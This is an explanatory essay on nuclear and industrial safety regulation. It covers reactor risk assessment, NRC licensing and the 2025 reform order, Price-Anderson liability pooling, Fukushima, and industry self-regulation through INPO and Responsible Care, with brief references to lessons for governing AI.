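### What "one in 10,000" means

Inspectors cannot directly verify that a reactor is safe enough, so engineers estimate its accident risk with probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the ways an accident could happen and calculates how often each would occur. They start with an event such as losing power from the grid, consider whether each safety system would then work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

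Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power three times a century. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the staff restore power too late one time in five. The frequency of core damage by this path is

0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0000024 per year

or about once in 400,000 years. That calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood or a bad batch of fuel also disables both together one time in 500, the frequency rises to about once in 70,000 years, six times as often. The least certain number in the calculation now matters most.

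The first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, suggested that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had been the main focus of licensing. The accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation, fitted that finding well.

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. About five in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the goal allows a risk of one in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths within ten miles. These risks are hard to calculate for a real plant, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark of no more than one core damage event per 10,000 years of reactor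 operation.

The United States has about 95 reactors. If every one of them only just met the benchmark, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be

95 × 1/10,000 = 0.0095 per year

or about one in 105 years. The chance of at least one such accident in a century would be around 61 percent. Most owners' assessments give lower frequencies, so this is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. But the benchmark applies to each reactor, and the national risk grows with the number of reactors. With four times as many, the same calculation gives an accident about every 26 years.

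The historical record is somewhat worse than the benchmark. The world's power reactors have had five core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in 2011. Five is too few for a precise estimate, and a single tsunami caused three of them.

Fukushima also shows what an assessment can miss. Verma and Williams point out that decisions made before construction began, about the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators, made the accident worse. An assessment that underestimates the largest wave will underestimate the risk, however carefully it treats pumps and valves. Sabotage has no reliable base rate, and engineers can't easily estimate the probability that managers will postpone repairs. An average accident frequency per reactor can also hide the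 chance of several reactors failing together.

A core-damage frequency doesn't measure harm either. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one event, although Chernobyl released vastly more radiation. Even an accident that kills nobody can force people from their homes and lead to cancelled projects in other countries. Verma and Williams quote a saying from the nuclear industry that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere".

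The NRC is nevertheless relying more on these assessments. Part 53, a licensing framework completed in March 2026, lets applicants propose their own overall measures of risk. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment was largely a supplement under the older rules but is central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies under Part 53. Companies are likely to use Part 53 for new types of reactor, which have the least operating history for estimating failure rates.

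### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

Much American nuclear regulation consists of detailed requirements. For example, the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) in a loss-of-coolant accident. A precise limit makes compliance easier to check, but it also ties the rule to a particular technology. A limit written for metal tubes in water makes little sense for the X-energy reactor, which uses helium as a coolant and coated particles as fuel.

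British regulators put more of the work on the operator, who has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator identifies what could go wrong, explains the protections and shows that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. British courts have taken that phrase to mean that a firm must adopt a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator then looks for weaknesses in the argument. The practice grew out of the licensing system for civil reactors that Britain introduced in 1959, two years after a fire at its Windscale plutonium reactor.

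The United States differs from Britain only in degree. American applicants also have to present a safety analysis, and British nuclear sites also have to obey standard licence conditions. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison of the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, Özcan reports that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, while developers have to demonstrate safety.

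The offshore oil industry adopted the safety case after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. On the evening of July 6, 1988, a pump failed on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. The night shift started a second pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve and fitted a temporary cover over the opening. The paperwork that should have warned them did not reach the control room. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines, feeding the fire, and then the gas pipelines burst.

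The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire without noticing that its system for controlling maintenance work had broken down. Cullen considered such inspections superficial. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and that the job of checking it move from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Regulations made in 1992 required each installation to have a safety case accepted by the new regulator.

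A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger properly. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A regulator therefore needs enough expertise to reject a weak argument, and any body that judges the safety cases some people now propose for AI will need it too.

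### Does licensing make nuclear power expensive?

Nuclear companies have long complained that American licensing is slow and costly, and they often cite NuScale's small reactor. NuScale applied for design certification on December 31, 2016. The application came with more than 2 million pages of supporting material, a company vice president told Fortune (2023). The NRC staff finished their safety evaluation on August 28, 2020, and the formal certification followed in January 2023, six years after the application.

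The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had complained during the review. NEI (2018) expected the review to cost NuScale $55 million to $65 million in fees, on top of $12 million for eight years of discussions before the application. It argued that this was too much for a design with a third as many safety systems as existing plants, and that the staff had asked for information they didn't need.

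These fees were a small part of the total cost. NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the information for its application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. Even at the top of NEI's range, the NRC's fees would equal about 15 percent of the $500 million. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) made the same point about another reactor project, saying that most of a widely quoted $800 million was what the designer would spend on developing and testing the reactor.

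This reply is only partly convincing. A responsible designer would test a new reactor even without a regulator, but it might test less and would certainly write fewer pages. The critics need to know how much of the $500 million NuScale would not have spent without the NRC, and the published totals don't show that.

Construction has cost far more than licensing. The two newest American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, got their licence in 2012 after a four-year review. The second began commercial operation in 2024, and the project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Regulation added some of that cost, because the NRC requires new designs to withstand the impact of a large aircraft and made the reactor's designer strengthen the outer building. But the project also suffered from an unfinished design, poor workmanship and the bankruptcy of its main contractor.

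Licensing can't be the whole reason for the industry's decline either. About a dozen American reactors closed in the years before 2025 as they struggled to compete with cheap natural gas, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Those plants already had licences. NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, cancelled its project ten months after the NRC certified the design. By then, the expected price of the electricity had risen sharply.

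### The 2025 order

President Trump took the industry's side in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which he signed on May 23, 2025. The order begins by contrasting the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the few it has authorised since. According to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order also suggests that the NRC designed its fees and timelines to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". The comparison of dates is weak evidence for such a motive, since utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed.

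Trump gave the NRC 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to rewrite its rules. The new rules had to require decisions within 18 months on new reactors and within 12 months on keeping old ones running. He also told the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards, cut its staff, reduce the advisory committee to its legal minimum, and weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The goal was to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

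In March 2026 the NRC said it would meet the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September it was clear that it would not. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker based on the NRC's own schedule, listed 15 rules with planned completion dates in 2027. They included the most important ones:

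| Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Challenges to licence applications | Final rule published November 3 |
| Reuse of federal reactor test data | NRC announced the final rule in October |
| Role of the advisory committee | Published November 17, to take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
| Microreactors | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
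| Main reactor licensing rules | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

Part 53 is not in the table because Congress had ordered it separately in a 2019 law. The proposed rewrite of the main licensing rules is 553 pages long and combines 17 sets of changes, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The finished rules mostly change procedure. The NRC created three tracks with fixed deadlines for challenges to applications, the slowest of them for reviews that usually take 18 months. It dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The advisory committee will keep at least seven members but lose its automatic role in licence renewals and its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. The new rule directs it towards "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The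 Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would end the hearing on some applications when no affected party asks for one, according to Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026). The Senate had not acted on it by mid-November.

The NRC is already making decisions faster. It finished reviewing the Dow and X-energy construction permit within 18 months, and the permit was the third for an advanced reactor in 2026. The 18 months don't include the talks that began in 2018 or the operating licence still to come. The permit doesn't guarantee that the plant will be built. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*.

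Critics question whether the NRC can still do a careful review at this speed. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's political independence, partly because it must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this in an interview for *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026), saying that the NRC still made its own decisions and would take longer than 18 months if safety required it.

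Outsiders will find it hard to test Nieh's assurance until the NRC refuses or delays an application the White House wants approved. The instruction to weigh economic benefits also brings back a little of the double role that Congress ended in 1974. Another of Trump's orders lets the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land without the NRC's direct involvement.

### Why reactor owners accepted licensing

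Dependence on the state was probably the strongest of the eight conditions in 1954. The government owned the fuel, had done most of the research and had trained many of the experts, so a company could not enter the business without accepting federal supervision.

Liability relief came three years later, when the Price-Anderson Act capped damages. Most utilities then were also local monopolies whose prices state officials set according to their costs. Unlike an aluminium smelter that sells at a world price, they could expect to pass much of the expense of regulation on to customers. This advantage has shrunk in the many states that later opened electricity generation to competition, which may help explain why there are now so many complaints about fees and delays.

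Households rarely choose which power station supplies them, but investors, local governments and industrial customers can choose whether to support a new reactor, and a licence helps win their trust. NuScale advertised its certification as a historic step, and X-energy's chief executive said that the Texas permit would give customers greater confidence. After Three Mile Island, the industry's shared reputation became a stronger reason for oversight, and operators added peer inspection through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

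The protection of secrets and advantage over rivals seem to have mattered less. An expensive licence protects established reactor designers from newcomers, but established companies have complained about it too. Reactor owners did influence the rules, first through the AEC's concern for their growth and later through their trade association.

A low commercial stake was plainly the missing condition, because a licence controls the product the company wants to sell. That gives the industry a lasting reason to seek easier terms even while it accepts the need for a licence. At the signing of Trump's orders, Joe Dominguez, the head of Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, complained that the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

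## Capping and pooling liability for nuclear accidents

Congress gave private companies the right to own reactors in 1954, but they were slow to use it. Two years later they had committed more than $150 million to five nuclear plants but had not started building any of them. Time magazine reported that the main obstacle was a lack of liability insurance. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took six days of testimony on the problem and published it as *Governmental Indemnity* (1956). Francis McCune, a vice president of General Electric, told the committee that liability was "the gravest problem now facing the atomic energy business".

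The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that utilities and manufacturers had said they would leave the nuclear industry unless Congress limited their liability. They also insisted that a major accident was extremely unlikely. The two claims are compatible, because a company may refuse to risk bankruptcy even when the chance is very small. Insurers would cover only about $60 million, while a March 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

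The utilities could keep burning coal, so their threat to stay out of nuclear power was credible. It also mattered to the AEC, which had a duty to promote private nuclear power, according to the regulator's own history, *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984).

Companies that ask for a benefit have a reason to exaggerate their need for it, and later testimony suggests that some did. By 1975 the large utilities and manufacturers were less sure that they would leave the nuclear industry without a cap. An executive of Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, testified that he would recommend building reactors even without one. But he doubted that his suppliers would take part, and several had already told him they would not. Small manufacturers, architects and engineers depended most on the cap, because a firm that earned little from a reactor part could face the same ruinous claims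 as the reactor's owner.

### From a federal guarantee to an industry pool

The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957. It required reactor owners to buy all the private liability insurance available, then $60 million, and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability at the combined $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the NRC, describes the law's two aims as ensuring that victims could collect money and removing the fear of enormous claims that kept companies out of the industry.

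In 1975 Congress began moving the government's share onto the industry. If an accident anywhere in the country used up the site's insurance, every owner of a large reactor would have to pay up to $5 million per reactor towards the remaining claims. These payments are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them after the loss. Each new large reactor made the pool bigger, and the government's share fell to zero in November 1982, when the 80th got its licence.

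| Year | Site insurance | Charge on all reactor owners | Federal government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million (63 reactors) | $105 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million (80 reactors) | None | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.0 billion (95 reactors) | None | $15.5 billion |

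The cap stayed at $560 million for 25 years while inflation reduced its value by about 70 percent. In 1988 Congress raised the charge to $63 million per reactor and indexed it to inflation. In 2024 Congress extended the act through 2065.

After an accident today, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this cover cost an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. Owners would then share any further damage equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The 95 reactors in the pool include one in California that has closed but still takes part. The total available is therefore

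$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = $15.51 billion

A 5 percent surcharge on the owners could raise this to about $16.3 billion. The money would arrive slowly, because owners can't be required to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate the pool would produce about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to collect in full. If the claims were larger, Congress would have to decide whether to pay them, and the act includes no source of funding for this.

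The federal guarantee still applies to reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity. NuScale's small reactors produce 77 megawatts each. A plant with six of them would need at most $74 million of insurance and would not join the pool. The government would pay claims above the plant's insurance, up to the old limit of $560 million. Taxpayers would therefore carry most of the covered risk for a new design, while the industry carries it for reactors with decades of operating experience.

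### One company to claim against

After an explosion at an ordinary factory, injured people may have to work out whether the owner, the designer, a parts supplier or a maintenance contractor was at fault, while each blames the others. The Price-Anderson Act makes the reactor's operator responsible for paying, an arrangement known as channelling. Victims can bring their claims to the operator, whose cover also protects anyone else who is legally liable. At Three Mile Island, this cover protected the plant's owners and the companies that had designed, supplied and maintained it.

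Channelling also lets insurers put all the money they are willing to risk into one policy per site, instead of dividing it among dozens of suppliers. But suppliers then have less to fear from selling a faulty part, so the operator and the regulator have to check their work more carefully.

A 1966 amendment made it easier to win a claim. If the NRC declares a severe release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up most of its legal defences. Victims then have to show only their injury or loss, its value, and that the radiation caused it, without proving that anyone was careless. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Proving the cause of an illness remains difficult, because a cancer caused by radiation looks much like any other cancer.

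Three Mile Island is the largest test of the Price-Anderson Act so far. Insurance adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living costs, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. The lawsuits didn't end until 2003. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the insurers paid roughly $71 million in total, of which $29 million went on expenses.

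All of that money came from the private insurance. No American accident has required money from the pool, so it isn't certain that every owner would pay. Officials worried about this when Congress considered the pool in the 1970s. A document at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes a bill under which the government could cover an owner's default, claim its property and revoke its licence. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that the companies they examined could afford charges of $20 million to $50 million a year. The present annual limit is near the bottom of that range.

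### Paying for someone else's accident

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays $500 million, and the owners of the country's 95 reactors pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed pays no more per reactor than the owner of a well-run one. If all the reactors are equally risky, a company with one reactor can expect about 99 percent of its payments to the pool to result from other companies' accidents.

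The pool therefore gives an owner little reason to spend money on its own safety, since most of the savings go to other companies. Owners have a much stronger reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, because a company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at one of them.

But the act gives owners no right to inspect one another's plants, and a careless owner pays the same charge per reactor as a careful one. To act on their shared interest, the owners needed a separate organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose ratings their property insurer takes into account. They founded it after Three Mile Island, when the pool had existed for several years, so the pool alone was evidently not enough to make them set it up.

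The prospect of damage to its own plant gives an owner a stronger financial reason to be careful. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site for such cleanups. According to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, the only company that sells this insurance, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, belongs to its policyholders. Owners therefore share much of the cleanup cost too, but the one that had the accident would still lose its reactor and years of revenue.

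### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the act call the cap a hidden subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents and their electricity looks cheaper than it is. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests the act as a model for AI companies, but also points out that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm.

The subsidy's value depends on how often an accident would exceed the pool and by how much. Arceneaux and colleagues collected reactor owners' own calculations of the damage their most extreme accidents would do off the site. The results ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The highest figure would leave about $40 billion unpaid. If the chance of such an accident were one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the subsidy would be worth

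$40 billion × 1/100,000 = $400,000 per reactor per year

If the chance were one in 10,000, the subsidy would be worth $4 million.

Published estimates of the subsidy from the liability cap vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 terms. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The two lower figures seem more plausible, but all three depend on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States.

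Supporters reply that the act gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance and for the pool, but not for limiting the owners' liability to what the pool can pay.

A better defence of the cap is that a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $5 billion loses the same amount whether a court awards $20 billion or $200 billion against it, so bankruptcy limits what it pays even without a statute. But the act's limit is much lower. If this company owns one reactor, it owes the pool at most about $166 million, including the surcharge, and keeps billions of dollars that victims might otherwise have claimed. The critics are right that the cap removes some of the incentive to be careful.

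The main reply to this is that a regulator can require precautions before an accident, such as a second emergency generator, whereas a damages claim comes afterwards and influences only managers who took a remote danger seriously. This is convincing as long as the regulator does its job, which the NRC failed to do when it let the Davis-Besse plant keep running with a corroded reactor lid.

### The Duke Power case

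In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two plants Duke Power was building challenged the cap in court. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional, finding that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible damage, encouraged irresponsibility, and gave victims nothing in return for the rights they lost.

To bring the case, the neighbours had to show that the act was harming them. They argued that Duke would probably not be able to finish the plants without it. The judge accepted this, largely because companies had been making the same argument to Congress since 1956 in support of the cap.

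The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the judge's decision in 1978, and no justice dissented. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the main opinion that the cap was an economic regulation, which courts should uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He conceded that any figure would be arbitrary in one sense, because nobody could know how bad the worst accident would be. But he wrote that Congress could reasonably rely on experts who thought damage above $560 million was extremely unlikely, and that it had promised in 1975 to take whatever further action was necessary.

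Burger rejected the claim that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, because it left the licensing process unchanged and because an accident might bankrupt the utility anyway. He also thought the act gave victims a fair exchange for the cap. Without the act, they might win a large judgment against a company that couldn't pay it, and the first to sue would take whatever money there was. The act guaranteed them a fund, shared it fairly and spared them from proving fault.

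This reasoning supports Congress's power to set a cap better than it supports the cap's size. Burger cited a government study that put the chance of an accident causing almost $14 billion of damage at one in a billion per reactor per year, though he noted that the Environmental Protection Agency had criticised the study. The accident at Three Mile Island, nine months after the ruling, made confidence in such a low estimate harder to justify, although claims from the accident stayed far below the cap.

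### Fukushima, where liability had no limit

Japan had chosen unlimited liability. Under a 1961 law, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for all the damage from an accident, even if it was not at fault. The law makes an exception for an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not accept that the tsunami of March 2011 qualified. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was therefore liable for all the damage. It had been required to hold only 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at the time) in insurance or other security for the site.

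Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion, a figure that probably includes other costs, such as cleaning up the plant. TEPCO could not have paid either sum. Within months the government created a public body to finance the compensation, partly with contributions from other nuclear utilities, and in 2012 the government took control of TEPCO. In effect, Japan set up an industry pool after the accident, with the state supplying the cash.

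The American pool would not have been large enough either. In 2011 it held about $12 billion for a single accident, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief Funds*, an NRC fact sheet from around that time. The Congressional Research Service calculates that, under the 2025 figures, liability for a release from three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because owners would pay the charge three times. That is about half the lower estimate for Fukushima, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

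Unlimited liability exposed TEPCO's shareholders to heavier losses than a cap would have, and their shares lost most of their value, but it did not make the company careful enough. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the plant, far above the level it was built to withstand. The company ordered further study and had not raised the plant's defences when the tsunami struck three years later.

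## Industry bodies that inspect their own members

After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners began inspecting one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American chemical companies adopted a common safety code after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, but each company reported on its own progress. Both industries hoped regulating themselves would help them avoid stricter laws. Many observers credit INPO with making reactors safer, while the chemical code has a much poorer record.

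### Why reactor owners wanted inspections

The accident at Three Mile Island had almost happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos urging it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake.

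The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO now has 22 members, whose chief executives make up most of its board. It employs 300 people and has about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, an interview with an INPO executive.

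Several of the eight conditions of acceptance held in 1979. The NRC was writing new rules, and a second accident might have ended the industry, so the alternative to self-regulation looked worse. The owners also shared a reputation and, through the liability pool, the cost of one another's accidents. INPO let them help write the standards and keep the inspection results private.

### From the plant visit to the grade

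The NRC checks whether an operator obeys the law, while INPO compares the plant with standards that often go further. For an evaluation, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies' plants. The team typically spends about two weeks at the plant being evaluated, watching the control room, following maintenance work and interviewing employees.

John Austin, the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the NRC papers that show how INPO dealt with the company's Peach Bottom plant (Austin 1988). After a visit in December 1985, the evaluators wrote a finding and a recommendation for each standard the plant had missed. One finding was that managers and supervisors were too little involved in daily work. INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's chief executive extracts with the recurring problems marked in the margin. The team then presented its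 findings to the chief executive in person, and Pate asked for a private meeting afterwards to discuss the overall grade. Plants with low grades (5 was then the lowest) got another visit to check their progress.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how Pate gathered the industry's chief executives in a closed meeting once a year and showed them the grade of every plant by name. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among people whose businesses his plant could ruin, which explains the book's title.

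A poor evaluation can also raise a member's insurance costs, because INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the owners' mutual property insurer. If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the member's chief executive and then its board, and INPO can finally suspend its membership.

INPO also works with the regulator, the NRC. It expects members to report their own violations of federal rules, and if a member doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. The NRC uses INPO's operating data and relies on an INPO-run board to accredit the training of plant staff. Panels of five people, three of them from outside the utilities, renew each accreditation every six years.

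### Peach Bottom

Rees treats Peach Bottom as a major test of INPO's power over a member.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant a 5, the lowest grade |
| October 1986 | Slight improvement raises the grade to 4 |
| March 31, 1987 | NRC orders a shutdown because operators have been sleeping on duty |
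| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 11, 1988 | Pate writes to the company's board |
| February 3, 1988 | Austin resigns as president |

INPO's evaluators had seen that the plant was badly managed, but six engineers from General Electric were the ones who reported the sleeping operators. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. They complained to the company's managers, who did nothing effective, and then told the NRC. INPO's evaluators were unlikely to catch operators asleep on a night shift because the plant's staff expected their visits.

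After the shutdown, the company blamed the operators. Pate thought the cause lay at headquarters, where managers had played down problems for years. In December 1987 he asked to see the company's internal investigation. Austin strongly resisted but gave way after a long telephone call. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of paper, mostly records of interviews, and no written conclusions. Interviewees described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

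In his letter of January 11, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but apparently nobody at headquarters had. The company had announced a reorganisation, which he expected to fail because it mostly moved the same managers into new positions. He enclosed a copy of the letter for every director and asked the company to show it to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC.

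Austin forwarded it to the NRC on January 29, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group. The chief executive, James Everett, also left that year.

Peer pressure probably helped remove the executives, but INPO had warned them in private for three years without getting the changes it wanted. By January 1988 the NRC had kept the reactors shut for more than nine months and had rejected the company's explanation, so the board could hardly ignore a letter that the NRC's chairman would also read. Without the shutdown, the directors might well have kept trusting their managers.

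### Secrecy and candour

INPO does not publish its evaluations or grades, so people who live near a plant can't find out what the industry's own inspectors think of it, even though they bear some of the risk. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public.

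INPO replies that employees speak frankly only if they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. This is plausible, since a maintenance worker who expects to read his words in a newspaper or a lawsuit will choose them carefully. The argument is weaker for grades, which don't identify anyone who gave an interview. Publishing grades might still do some harm, because managers would probably contest every low one and evaluators might become more generous.

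Secrecy also makes INPO's own claims hard to check. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events" from its 2021 level. It uses the term for possible precursors of more serious events. In the chapter it wrote for the NRC report in January 2025, INPO described this goal as "proving to be challenging". A year later, its executive Jeff Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true, but outsiders don't have the data to check.

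INPO probably contributed to improvements at American nuclear plants, but nobody has measured by how much. The typical reactor now produces more than 93 percent of the electricity it could, up from around 60 percent in the early 1980s, and radiation doses to workers are near their lowest ever. Rees concluded from his research inside the industry that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It did not prevent the corrosion that workers discovered at Davis-Besse in 2002. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every owner joined at about the same time, which left no similar reactors outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earned more by keeping their plants running.

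### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is easier to evaluate because many companies never joined it. The industry's American trade association adopted the programme in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant told chemical companies apart, so a careful company couldn't easily protect its reputation on its own.

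All members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required measures such as a waste-reduction programme but let each company decide how much waste to cut. Every year each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

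King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of companies in Responsible Care grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and judged the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

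Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but hardly at all among members. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade.

When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. That method depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

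Another problem is that joining was voluntary. A company might join because it expects trouble cutting its pollution, and would then look worse than non-members even if the programme helped it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using local pressure on a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the codes then costs Dow less, so it becomes more likely to join, and its plant in Louisiana joins too. Since the pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, any change there is more likely to come from the programme. The method fails if Dow also transfers cleaner technology between the plants, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for signs of this.

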